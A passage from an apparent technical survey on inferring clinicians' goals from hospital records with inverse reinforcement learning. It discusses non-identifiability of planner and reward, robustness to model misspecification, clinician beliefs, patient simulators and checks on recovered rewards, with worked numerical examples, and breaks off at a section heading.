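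The three unknowns are the size of one group and the two rates, so determining them takes three decisions per patient. Under the half-and-half mixture, 46.1% of patients get the drug all three times, compared with 45.2% under the 60–40 mixture, so distinguishing the mixtures would still take thousands of patients.

*Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions*, published by Monica Babes and colleagues in 2011, introduced a method for this problem. The method starts with a guess at each group's reward and calculates the probability that each course of decisions came from each group. It then refits each reward, weighting the courses by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. In the example, a patient who got the drug in all five of their low-pressure hours would have a 98.7% chance of being in the cure group, and one who got it in two of the five would have a 99.7% chance of being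 in the comfort group.

These calculations assume that the decisions for one patient are independent once we know the group. Real decisions also persist because staff leave an infusion running or the same clinician is on duty all night, and the method could mistake either for a difference in goals. The method also doesn't explain what the groups it finds represent. The patients who rarely get the drug might be receiving comfort care, or they might be the bleeding patients of the previous section, whose clinicians wanted a cure and knew the drug wouldn't help. Distinguishing these cases would take information beyond the pattern of doses, such as orders and notes.

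The goal of a patient's care can also change from cure to comfort during a hospital stay. In a 2022 study of mice in a maze, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues let the weights on several goals drift over time. Their approach needs long records and an assumption about how quickly goals change. A family meeting can change a patient's goals within an hour, so a model that allowed only slow drift would spread the change over the surrounding hours.

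### A planner and a reward from one record

So far we have assumed that clinicians follow the softmax model for some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use **planner** to mean whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. They ask whether perfect knowledge of someone's policy and environment is enough to infer both the planner and the reward.

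It isn't, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into the recorded policy. Take a clinician who always gives the drug at low pressure and never at normal pressure. Each of these descriptions fits:

- The clinician values nothing and would treat patients this way whatever the reward.
- The clinician gets a reward of 1 for each recorded treatment and 0 for any other, and looks no further than the present hour.
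- The clinician loses 1 for each recorded treatment and always picks the worst available action.

A record that fits a competent clinician who wants normal pressure also fits a perfectly incompetent one who wants low pressure. Observing the clinician in more hospitals wouldn't necessarily distinguish between these two explanations, since an incompetent clinician could fail in the same way everywhere.

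Preferring the simplest description does little to rule out the three odd descriptions or the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given the shortest pair that fits, a program can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, which adds very little length. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three odd descriptions, so each is nearly as short as the shortest pair. The mirror image is about as short as the original because it needs only two changes of sign.

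They also conjecture that a sensible pair is probably longer than the odd ones. They argue that it would have to specify which biases a person has and how strong each is, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias even when they agree on the behaviour. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the shortest program.

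We rule out the explanation that intensivists aim for shock and fail, but we do so from what we know about doctors, not from anything in the record. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. They call such outside knowledge a **normative assumption**, and they think a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. In practice, less extreme explanations are harder to choose between. A clinician may give a drug often because they dread low blood pressure or because they overrate the drug, and general knowledge about doctors doesn't tell us which.

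### How wrong the behavioural model can be

If we have to assume something about planners, we need to know how much harm a wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate analyze this for the usual models. In the stricter version of their test, a model is robust to an error if the rewards inferred with it still rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

By that test, a wrong temperature is the only harmless error in either softmax model, because it rescales the rewards without changing any ranking. But the temperature must be the same in every state. Suppose clinicians choose more carefully at normal pressure, with a temperature of 0.25, than during an episode of low pressure, with a temperature of 1. Their reluctance to give the drug at normal pressure then reflects a penalty of 0.55 units instead of 2.20.

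That is enough to reverse a comparison in the running example. For a patient who starts at low pressure, giving the drug every hour is 10.9 units worse than never giving it if the fit uses a temperature of 1 throughout. If the fit uses the correct temperatures on the same record, giving it every hour is 1.9 units better.

A researcher who needs only the best policy can accept many more errors. The softmax model that assumes perfect action from the next step on still identifies the best policy if clinicians choose the best action most often in every state and sometimes choose each of the others. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The mixture of cure and comfort patients violates this condition because the most common choice at low pressure is the drug, which is wrong for half the patients. The model of perfectly optimal behaviour allows no error under either test.

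Skalse and Abate also consider small errors. If the clinician is nearly indifferent, a slight change in the policy can lead to a very different inferred reward. For example, giving the drug in 51% of hours suggests a preference for it, while giving it in 49% suggests the opposite. This matters less when preferences are strong, and they suggest ruling out rewards that are close to zero.

Their results for a wrong discount factor or transition model look worse. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that even a tiny error in either assumption can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they regard as very large. Potential shaping causes the problem with the discount factor. Its added terms cancel over a stay only if everyone uses the same discount factor. Otherwise they leave a remainder, which can be any size because the potentials can be any size.

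The theorems describe worst cases over all possible rewards. With the two-penalty reward from the running example, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 moves the penalty for an hour of low pressure only from 6.08 to 6.19. Restricting the reward to two penalties keeps the error small by excluding the enormous potentials, but this restriction is justified only if clinicians' goals have that form. A nearly correct model therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, though a particular study may still be fairly stable, which a researcher can check by refitting with slightly different assumptions.

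### Modelling what clinicians believe

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to model clinicians' errors directly. *Explaining by Imitating* does this with a method called INTERPOLE. From the treatment record, it jointly estimates how each test changes the doctor's probabilities that the patient is healthy, mildly impaired or demented, and at which probabilities the doctor tends to switch from one action to another. The method doesn't require the doctor's beliefs to be accurate or the actions to be optimal, and it doesn't include a reward.

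A simulation shows why beliefs matter. The simulated doctor thought a diagnostic test missed fewer sick patients than it did, and tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor did this when about 90% sure the patient was healthy. A method that first estimated the test's true accuracy and assumed the doctor knew it put the threshold at about 70%.

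Suppose half of all patients are sick, and the doctor believes that a sick patient is a third as likely to test negative as a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, after two negative tests the doctor is 90% sure that the patient is healthy. If a sick patient is really two thirds as likely to test negative, the correct figure is only 69%. A researcher who uses the correct figure will think the doctor is content with 69% certainty, and will mistake a false belief for a tolerance of risk.

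The simulated doctor updated beliefs in the way the method assumes, so the test favoured the method. The real data covered 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, where the decision every six months was whether to order an MRI scan. The fitted model suggested that 6.5% of patients had a scan later than they should have, and that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary.

This conclusion rests on a model that predicted scans only slightly better than chance. Given one visit with a scan and one without, it rated the first as more likely to have a scan about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A less interpretable neural network reached 61%. The initiative is also a research study with a schedule of scans, so many of the decisions may reflect its protocol rather than a doctor's beliefs. Of nine clinicians surveyed, seven preferred the decision boundaries to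 a reward function as a description of the policy, which is evidence that the boundaries are readable but not that they are right. *Explaining by Imitating* disclaims any ability to identify a doctor's real intentions.

Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling lets a researcher fix some parts of a description of how clinicians make decisions, including the reward, and infer the others. A hospital could fix the reward that it thinks clinicians ought to pursue, then ask how consistently they seem to pursue it. The method can measure flexibility (how far clinicians depart from a default policy to gain reward), optimism about how treatments will turn out, and how readily clinicians change their beliefs.

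The default policy can represent a guideline. In a simplified version of the model, the log-odds of giving the drug are the log-odds under the guideline plus the drug's long-run advantage divided by the temperature. Suppose the guideline alone would lead clinicians to give the drug in 70% of low-pressure hours. That accounts for 0.85 of the log-odds of 1.39 in the record and leaves 0.54 for the clinicians' own preference. If we left the guideline out of the model, we would attribute all 1.39 to preference.

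However, any error in the fixed part causes errors in the inferred part. If the fixed reward has no term for patients' wishes, a clinician who withholds a drug because the patient refused it may seem pessimistic about the drug. Jarrett and colleagues present the results as an "as-if" account of behaviour, not a claim about what happens in a clinician's head. Such an account can help compare clinicians who have similar patients, but if their patients differ, that may explain a difference in measured optimism.

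### Comparing doctors who see similar patients

Health economists use staff schedules to compare clinicians whose patients are similar. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a 2022 paper by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, does this to study how radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is working at the time, so radiologists at the same hospital and on the same shift should have similar patients on average. When a radiologist finds no pneumonia, later visits can reveal whether the patient had it.

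To see how this separates skill from preference, suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 similar X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients and misses 20 who have it. If the second were equally skilled but more worried about missing pneumonia, they would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. If the second instead diagnoses 120 and misses 30, they must be less able to tell which X-rays show pneumonia, because a greater willingness to diagnose would on its own reduce the misses.

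Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Moving from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The researchers estimated that skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses, and concluded that radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists therefore have good reason to diagnose more freely, even if they share their colleagues' goals. If we fitted a reward to diagnosis rates alone, we would mistake this difference in skill for a difference in preferences.

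Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) tests for mistakes without a full model of skill. It assumes that some recorded characteristics help predict the outcome but don't affect what the decision-maker wants. If no preferences consistent with this assumption can explain the choices, the decision-maker must be making systematic prediction errors. Rambachan applied the test to New York judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and estimated that at least 20% of them made such errors.

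These designs work best for a single decision with an outcome that someone can check later, such as whether a patient had pneumonia when the radiologist read the X-ray. But when a patient recovers after receiving a vasopressor, no later visit will show whether they would have recovered without it. Intensive care clinicians also make many decisions in a row, and each takes over patients whom colleagues have already treated. Even if staff schedules showed that some clinicians start vasopressors more often than others, inferring whether their goals differ would require assumptions about how patients respond.

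### Ranking decisions by a rule

Another way to allow for clinicians' mistakes is to label some of them before fitting the reward. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment and 7,234 of diabetes treatment. They wrote a clinical rule that flags decisions followed by an immediate bad effect, especially when a better option was evident. They judged single steps rather than whole stays because a patient may survive after some poor treatment or die after good treatment.

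They trained one policy to imitate the flagged decisions and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the flagged ones. For sepsis, they also created a middle policy by drawing half its actions from each. They used the three ranked policies to learn a reward that reflects differences in decision quality. Compared with the best competing method, treatment based on that reward had an estimated 19.6% lower mortality for sepsis and an estimated 12.2% lower rate of high blood sugar for diabetes. Both figures are estimates from existing records, not results from treating new patients.

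The rule supplies the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, and has the advantage that other clinicians can read it and object to it. But the reward then reflects the rule as well as the clinicians' goals. Nobody followed the middle policy, so its place in the ranking contains no information about what any clinician wanted. Unobserved goals also remain a problem. In the mixture example, clinicians leave many comfort patients without the drug, and the pressure usually stays low. A rule that labels untreated low pressure as a poor decision would lead the fitted reward to penalise clinicians for respecting their patients' wishes.

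### Differences in care between groups

The same difficulty arises when researchers look for unequal treatment. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) set out to fit a policy to sepsis patients in one group, apply it to patients in another, and measure how far the second group's actual treatment departs from the treatment the policy would select. The groups differ by sex, ethnicity, insurance or the treatment guidelines in force. The data cover 9,306 patients from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 from the 12 hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system.

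Jeong and colleagues have good reason to look for differences in treatment between women and men, because they cite earlier findings that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive advanced life support such as mechanical ventilation. Their method can show whether a difference persists among patients with similar records, and the hospital network's data begin in the emergency room, where some differences may arise. But we can interpret the difference as unequal care only if we know that clinicians had the same aims for both groups.

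Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another are receiving comfort care, and clinicians treat patients identically when the aim of care is the same. The first group would get the drug in 84% of low-pressure hours and the second in 73%. Clinicians would therefore appear to undertreat the second group when judged against a policy fitted to the first. The 40 clinical features that Jeong and colleagues selected include vital signs, laboratory results and a coma score, but no record of limits on treatment, so their model could not adjust for the difference in comfort care.

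Adjusting for treatment limits could also hide an injustice. The 11-point gap may reflect respect for patients' wishes if more patients in the second group chose comfort care. But if doctors were quicker to suggest comfort care to that group, the inequality lies in the decision to change goals, and comparing only patients with the same goals would hide it. A study would have to examine that decision separately, including who raised it and how ill the patient was at the time.

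## When a simulator stands in for the patient

IRL depends on what would have happened to patients under treatments that clinicians did not choose, and no record contains that. Researchers estimate this with a **simulator**, a computer model of how patients respond to treatment. When they fit a reward to real records, the simulator supplies the transition model, and errors in that model can lead to wrong conclusions about what clinicians want. Researchers also use simulators to test IRL methods. They write a reward, simulate clinicians who pursue it, and check whether the method recovers it. A simulator can work for such a test without resembling any real patient, so evidence that it suits one of these uses may be irrelevant to the other.

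### What the simulators were checked for

Physiological simulators solve equations that describe processes in the body. The UVA/Padova simulator models glucose and insulin in 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, who differ in traits such as how strongly they respond to insulin. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in testing algorithms that control insulin pumps, though developers still had to test the algorithms on people. In 2014, Visentin and colleagues compared simulations from a newer version with 96 after-meal glucose profiles from 24 patients in a clinical trial and reported a good match.

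Those checks support using the simulator to judge whether an insulin algorithm is safe enough to try on people. They give weaker support for a study of insulin in intensive care, where infection and steroids change how patients respond to it. Comparing glucose curves also cannot show what a clinician expected a dose to do.

Tumour models have a narrower basis. In 2012, Benjamin Ribba and colleagues published equations for low-grade glioma that divide the tumour into growing and quiescent tissue, much like the glioma simulator described earlier. They developed the equations on tumour diameters from 21 patients who had one kind of chemotherapy, then fitted them to 24 patients who had another kind and 25 who had radiotherapy. The fit was good in all three groups. But when a simulated doctor chooses when to treat, the simulator must predict how a tumour would have grown if, for example, chemotherapy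 had started six months later, and a good fit to what did happen is only indirect evidence that it can.

Other simulators are built only from transitions counted in hospital records, with no model of physiology. ICU-Sepsis, which Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas released in 2024, has about 700 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, all derived from MIMIC-III. Its developers offer it as a benchmark for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice. If clinicians rarely gave a treatment in some state, the simulator by default assigns it the average effect of the treatments they gave more often there. This is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for IRL. If clinicians avoided the treatment because it harms patients in that state, the simulator omits that harm, and IRL would have to attribute the avoidance to a dislike of the treatment itself.

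Simulators of this kind also inherit the time steps of their data. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) argue that fixed time windows create a fictional version of clinical events, so that a policy can look good in retrospective evaluation and still do harm in use. They offer a dataset rather than a simulator, with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients, one at the actual time of each blood glucose check. They trained the same algorithms with later rewards discounted either by 5% per decision or by 0.1% per minute, and the learned policies differed. A four-hour wait for the next check reduces a reward by 21% under the per-minute rule, whereas the per-decision rule reduces it by 5% however long the wait. Frost and Harris wrote the reward themselves, so they didn't measure how timing affects an inferred goal.

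A **digital twin** is a simulator fitted to one patient and updated as new measurements arrive. The best evidence for such models also comes from diabetes. In 2025, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 72 people with insulin pumps could replay their own data under different settings, while software used their twins to retune the pumps every two weeks. Time in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%. This is stronger evidence than a match to old records, because people lived with the settings that the twins recommended. The trial supports using twins to tune pumps, but inferring goals from patients' past dose choices would require separate evidence that the patients expected what their twins predict.

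### How a wrong drug effect becomes a wrong goal

Suppose the reward in the running example has only two penalties, c for each dose and k for each hour of low pressure. Suppose also that the simulator has one error: when pressure is low, the drug restores it to normal 50% of the time instead of 70%. With watching alone, pressure returns to normal 30% of the time in both the simulator and real patients, so the drug raises that chance by 0.2 in the simulator and 0.4 in real patients. Let d be this increase and g the value gap, V(normal) − V(low).

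With a temperature of 1, the log-odds of giving the drug equal its long-run advantage over watching. At normal pressure the drug doesn't affect the next hour, so its only effect on the total is the penalty:

log(0.1 / 0.9) = −c

This gives c = 2.20 whatever the simulator assumes about low pressure. When pressure is low, the drug also brings a discounted gain:

log(0.8 / 0.2) = −c + 0.9 · d · g

The left-hand side is 1.39, so g = (1.39 + 2.20) / (0.9 · d), or 3.98 / d. To get from the gap to the penalty, we use the fact that V(s) equals Q(s, watch) − log π(watch | s):

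V(normal) = 0.9 · [0.9 · V(normal) + 0.1 · V(low)] − log 0.9

V(low) = −k + 0.9 · [0.3 · V(normal) + 0.7 · V(low)] − log 0.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives g = k + 0.54 · g − 1.50. Therefore

k = 1.50 + 0.46 · g = 1.50 + 1.83 / d

The penalty for an hour of low pressure is 6.1 with the true effect of 0.4 and 10.7 with the simulator's effect of 0.2. The table shows the results for other errors.

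| Drug's success rate in the simulator | Inferred penalty for an hour of low pressure | The same, in doses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 70% (true) | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| 40% | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| 20% | −16.8 | −7.6 |

Underestimating the drug's effect distorts the penalty more than overestimating it by the same amount, because d is in the denominator. In the last row the drug does worse than watching, so the clinicians appear to want low pressure. A model fitted to records can easily make this mistake, because clinicians give drugs to the patients they are most worried about.

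When we run each reward in the table in its own simulator, it reproduces the recorded 80% and 10% exactly, so we can't detect the error by checking action agreement. The error appears when someone uses the reward with a better transition model. A softmax clinician with a penalty of 10.7 would give real patients the drug in 97% of low-pressure hours.

How much this matters depends on the decision. For real patients, every reward in the first four rows has the same best policy, which is to treat every hour of low pressure and no hour of normal pressure. But suppose the only available drug had the same effect on pressure and three times the penalty. The best policy would then be to leave low pressure untreated under the correct reward, but to treat it under the reward from the 50% simulator.

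### The effect the clinician believed in

The d in these equations is the effect the clinicians expected when they chose. If they believed the drug works half the time, the penalty that explains their choices is 10.7, even if the drug actually works 70% of the time. A researcher with a perfectly accurate simulator would infer a penalty of 6.1. The inaccurate simulator would give the right penalty, because its error happens to match the clinicians' belief.

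An accurate simulator is therefore the right choice only where clinicians know the effects of treatment well. They probably know how a vasopressor affects blood pressure, because they can watch the change on a monitor within minutes. They are much less likely to know the risk of slow or rare harms, such as kidney damage two days later. Before fitting the reward, a researcher could show clinicians a sample of cases and ask them to estimate the chance of recovery under each treatment. If their estimates differ from the simulator's, the researcher can fit the reward with both.

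In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine tried to infer such beliefs from behaviour. They used tasks with known goals to estimate how a person thinks their actions work, then used the estimates to infer the person's goals in other tasks. The method needs known goals because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. However, few decisions in a hospital record have a goal that everyone would agree on in advance.

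### How accurate a simulator must be

A researcher may infer a reward using one transition model when the behaviour came from another. Theorem 62 in Skalse and Abate's paper shows that if the two models differ at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, whichever transition model we use to judge the policies. The result applies to both softmax and perfectly optimal behaviour.

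The proof relies on moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Take the earlier bonus of 3 when the drug works and penalty of 7 when it fails. In real patients these average zero, so they don't affect treatment and can't be detected in the record. In the 50% simulator they average −2 per dose. A more accurate simulator reduces this error, but a larger bonus and penalty increase it again. If the simulator's success rate is 69%, the average is only −0.1, but with a bonus of 300 and a penalty of 700 it is −10. These larger numbers can't be ruled out from the record, because they also average zero in real patients.

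With the two-penalty form, a small error in the success rate has only a small effect on the penalties, as with a wrong discount factor. A success rate of 69% changes the penalty for low pressure only from 6.1 to 6.2.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove a more reassuring kind of result. They compare two learned policies, one from an expert whose environment matches the learner's and one from an expert whose environment differs. Rewards depend only on the state. When both policies run in the learner's environment, their values differ by at most

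γ · R / (1 − γ)² · D

Here R is the largest absolute reward in any state, and D measures how far apart the two environments are. D is the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to estimate how accurate a learned simulator needs to be.

Our example shows how demanding that is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 90 · R · D. A success rate of 50% instead of 70% makes the chances of success and failure each wrong by 0.2, so D is 0.4 and the bound is 36R. But if the only reward is a penalty of R for each hour of low pressure, a patient whose pressure is always low loses only 10R, so a bound of 36R is uninformative. To guarantee a loss of no more than one hour's penalty, D would have to be below 1/90, which requires a success rate accurate to within about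 0.6 percentage points. Estimating a 70% rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 26,000 treated hours, and a realistic model has hundreds of states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier in the bound rises from 90 to 9,900.

Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so the loss is that large in some problems, though it will be smaller in most. The bound doesn't contradict Theorem 62, because it limits the size of the rewards and concerns only how well the learned policy performs. A policy can perform well while the reward behind it is wrong, so the bound is little help to someone who wants to know what clinicians value.

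Their learner works by matching the time the expert spends in each state, and this can expose a bad simulator. Under the recorded clinicians, a patient who starts with low pressure has 2.54 discounted hours of it. In the 50% simulator, the patient would have 2.97 even if the clinician treated every hour of low pressure. No policy can match the record, so the simulator must be wrong. Viano and colleagues give a condition for when a match exists, but as stated it would be met here, because it requires only that a set of linear equations have a solution. The solution in this case would give the drug in 160% of low-pressure hours.

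They also propose a cautious version of the method, which looks for a policy that still does well under the least favourable transition model within a chosen distance of the learner's own. This protects performance, which helps with imitation. But they acknowledge that a learner who doesn't know the expert's environment can't recover the expert's true intention just by choosing a training environment, unless that environment happens to be close to the expert's.

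### Predicting what other treatments would have done

Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, build the patient model into the reward itself. Their method, counterfactual IRL, describes a clinician by how much weight they put on each predicted result of a treatment. For a cancer drug, the reward might be

R(h, a) = w₁ · (predicted tumour volume) + w₂ · (predicted side effects)

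where h is the patient's whole history and both predictions are for the next step after treatment a. A doctor who wants both to be small has negative weights. If w₁ is larger in size, the doctor treats more aggressively.

The predictions have to account for confounding, since doctors may give a drug mainly to patients whose tumours have been growing, and who also tend to have worse symptoms. To make treated and untreated patients comparable, Bica and colleagues use a neural network that summarises each patient's history while keeping as little information as possible about which treatment came next.

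The remaining steps are those of apprenticeship learning, and the network estimates the totals of the predicted results under each candidate policy. The method of Lee and colleagues had to start from a policy that resembled what clinicians do, but this isn't necessary here because the network can predict the result of any treatment.

Bica and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated courses with planted weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, counterfactual IRL came closest to these weights. A version with an ordinary predictive network got the order of importance right, but its weights varied much more between runs, and a version that used only the latest measurements failed. The three methods matched 81.8%, 77.8% and 62.5% of the simulated doctor's actions, respectively. Across all six combinations of weights and discount factor tested, counterfactual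 IRL matched between 73.2% and 89.5% of actions, more than its competitors every time.

The results are good evidence that history and the adjustment for past treatment matter when treatment depends on both. They don't show that the method works on real tumours, because the simulated tumour is an invented equation in which volume depends on its last five values and the last five treatments. A similar equation governs side effects. The data include both variables that affect the doctor's choices, so the simulation satisfies the assumption of no hidden confounders by construction.

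Real records don't guarantee that the assumption holds. The weights multiply the predictions, so they mean what they appear to mean only if the predictions are right. Bica and colleagues say that the assumption is necessary for causal inference but doesn't constrain the IRL, which is true only in that the algorithm will run on any predictions it receives. In the bleeding example, the network could adjust only for recorded history, so it would still greatly overstate the drug's benefit.

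Bica and colleagues also applied the method to 6,631 patients from MIMIC-III who received antibiotics. It matched 83.4% of treatment decisions, against 77.5% for the version with the ordinary network. It gave the most weight to temperature, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with guidelines, since both are signs of infection. But doctors start antibiotics because of a fever and stop them when it resolves, so a method could give temperature a large weight because it predicts treatment well, even if the doctors were trying to clear the infection and used the fever only as evidence of it. Bica and colleagues describe the weights as an account of how doctors effectively behave, not of what they compute.

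### Inferring the patient from the clinician

If good clinicians choose one treatment over another, that is some evidence that the first works better. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, use this evidence to fill in what the records don't show about patients. While IRL infers the reward, their method takes the reward as known, assumes that clinicians are nearly optimal, and infers the transition model.

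The method first estimates a transition model in the usual way, by counting observed transitions. It then requires every treatment that clinicians gave in a state to be worth at least ε more, in the long run, than every treatment they never gave there. If they gave several treatments in a state, the values of those treatments must lie within ε of one another. The method looks for a transition model that meets these requirements and is close to the count-based estimate. Many models qualify, so a second version draws a large sample of them to show how uncertain the treatments' effects remain.

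The requirements matter most for treatments without data. In one hospital state where clinicians had never given the treatment labelled IV, estimating from counts gave every next state the same probability. An older method that combines the softmax model with the counts put all the probability on a single next state, which Benac and colleagues rightly call unrealistic. Their own method gave the next states nearly equal probabilities, but they could still be ranked by likelihood.

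In a study of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV, the policy from the inferred model picked an action that clinicians had used in every state, compared with 52% of states for the policy from counting. The method guarantees this result, because it allows only transition models in which the clinicians' treatments are best. Artificial problems with a known transition model are more informative. In one set, the policy chose the best action in 58% of states, up from 29%, but the total error in the transition probabilities fell by only 8%. In the other, the share rose from 31% to 56% and the error fell by 3%. The method can therefore greatly improve decisions while the simulated patient remains almost as inaccurate as before.

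Benac and colleagues argue that experts can write down the reward for managing low blood pressure more easily than they can describe physiology. If so, the method is a sensible way to use what clinicians know. But it makes the resulting simulator unsuitable for inferring those clinicians' goals. We can see why by turning round the equation for k. Suppose we had lost all data on the drug's success and had to infer its effect from the clinicians' choices under the softmax model:

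d = 1.83 / (k − 1.50)

If we assume that an hour of low pressure has a penalty of 6.1, we infer that the drug adds 0.4 to the chance of recovery, but if we assume 10.7, we infer that it adds only 0.2. A colleague who uses IRL on our second simulator to find out how much clinicians mind low pressure will get back the 10.7 we assumed, with a perfect fit. If we replace the softmax model with near-optimality, IRL returns a range instead of a single number, but the range still reflects the assumed reward. The drug's effect has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a trial or the hours in which staff schedules or shortages determined who got the drug.

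Benac and colleagues also describe a version that learns the reward and the transition model together. In their test, simulated experts crossed a grid of 25 squares, and the resulting policies scored 115.4 with the learned reward and 115.7 with the true one. But the method penalised departures from a starting guess at the reward, which already put the correct 10 points on the goal square and nothing elsewhere. The method mainly had to learn a small penalty for each move and a larger one for crossing certain squares. The comparison scored the policies rather than the reward, so it can't show that the method learned these penalties.

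### What recovering a planted reward can show

In a planted-reward test, the researcher decides how the simulated clinicians behave, usually by giving them the model of behaviour that the method assumes. Bica and colleagues' simulated doctor is typical. Its reward is a weighted sum of next-step results, the form the method fits. The chance of treatment rises with its long-run value along an S-shaped curve, much as in the softmax model. The method also receives the correct discount factor. With the weights limited to a total size of 1, the method has little left to recover except the ratio of two weights.

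The running example shows how much such agreement contributes. All the simulated clinicians in the table have the same planted reward, which penalizes a dose by 2.2 and an hour of low pressure by 6.1. We fit the two penalties using the softmax model, the true transition model, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.

| How the simulated clinicians differ from the method's assumptions | Recovered penalty for a dose | Recovered penalty for low pressure | Ratio |
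|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| They plan as if they will act perfectly from the next hour on | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| They choose more consistently (temperature 0.5) | 4.4 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| They believe the drug works 50% of the time | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| They use a discount factor of 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The fit in the first row was certain to succeed because it reverses the equations that generated the data. With a limited number of simulated patients, such a test can still find programming errors and show how much data the method needs. The other rows show which assumptions matter. Planning with the other softmax convention hardly changes the answer, and a different temperature changes the scale but not the ratio. A mistaken belief about the drug nearly halves the apparent concern about low pressure, and a shorter outlook reduces it by more than half. All five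 fits reproduce the simulated treatment exactly, so a researcher who didn't know the planted reward couldn't tell from the match that an inferred reward was wrong.

Skalse and Abate cite larger experiments of this kind from 2021, in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases from behavioural psychology. Assuming the wrong bias could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model of the bias reduced them. Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that human demonstrations differ measurably from those the standard models generate, so the matched case in the first row is the least like a hospital.

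A failure in a matched test, such as the wrong slope for glucose in Chang and colleagues' simulation, is more informative than a success. If a method can't recover a reward when its own assumptions hold, we have no reason to trust what it infers about real clinicians, whose goals and beliefs may not fit those assumptions.

A researcher could also replace the simulated clinicians with intensivists, who would treat virtual patients after being told how much weight to give low pressure relative to doses. The researcher would still choose the goal, but the beliefs, habits and mistakes would be the clinicians' own. If the method recovered the instructed weights, that would be evidence for its behavioural model, although an hour with a virtual patient has none of the fatigue, competing demands or fear of harm that shape decisions on a ward.

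## Checking a recovered reward

Researchers know the true reward in a planted-reward test, but nobody knows the true reward behind a hospital's records. Researchers can therefore only test a reward inferred from those records indirectly, by looking for signs that it is wrong. Failing a check is a good reason to distrust the reward, but a wrong reward could still pass every check below. The first checks need only the original data.

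### What agreement is worth

Most studies use action agreement as their main evidence. In the running example, the clinicians give the drug in about 20% of hours, so a program that never gave it would match 80% of their decisions. Giving the drug whenever blood pressure is low, which is the best rule based on blood pressure alone, would match 89%. An agreement of 85% is therefore only about halfway between never giving the drug and following the best blood-pressure rule.

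A fitted reward needs rivals on the same held-out patients:

- **Repeating the last treatment** shows how much agreement comes from habit. With short time steps, this rule alone can score very high.
- **Equal weights** show whether the fitted values matter. In the ventilator study by Yu and colleagues they barely did, with 53.9% agreement for the fitted weights and 53.5% for equal ones.
- **Random weights** show whether the reward could have fitted badly. If most random sets do as well as the fitted one, the weights tell us nothing about goals.
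- **Plain imitation**, which uses no reward, shows how predictable the treatment is. A reward that falls well short of it has missed something the state reveals. A reward that equals it has only reproduced the behaviour, which many other rewards could also do.

Agreement measures only whether a model's most likely action matches the recorded treatment, so a model that gave that treatment a 51% probability scores the same as one that gave it 99%. The probability each model gave to the recorded treatments is a better score. To estimate its margin of error, a researcher should resample whole patients rather than single steps, because decisions within one stay are related.

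Another control is to shuffle the treatments across all hours, keep the model of how patients respond, and fit the reward again. In the example, the drug would then appear in 20% of hours at either pressure, and the fitted penalty for low pressure would drop to zero. If a method still infers a strong preference for avoiding low pressure from the shuffled records, that preference is an artifact of the method.

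Tan and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the grades from their discharge summaries. The correlations between the learned reward and six measures of outcome and treatment had absolute values of 0.18 to 0.59 with the real grades and no more than 0.12 with the shuffled ones.

### The whole set of rewards that fit

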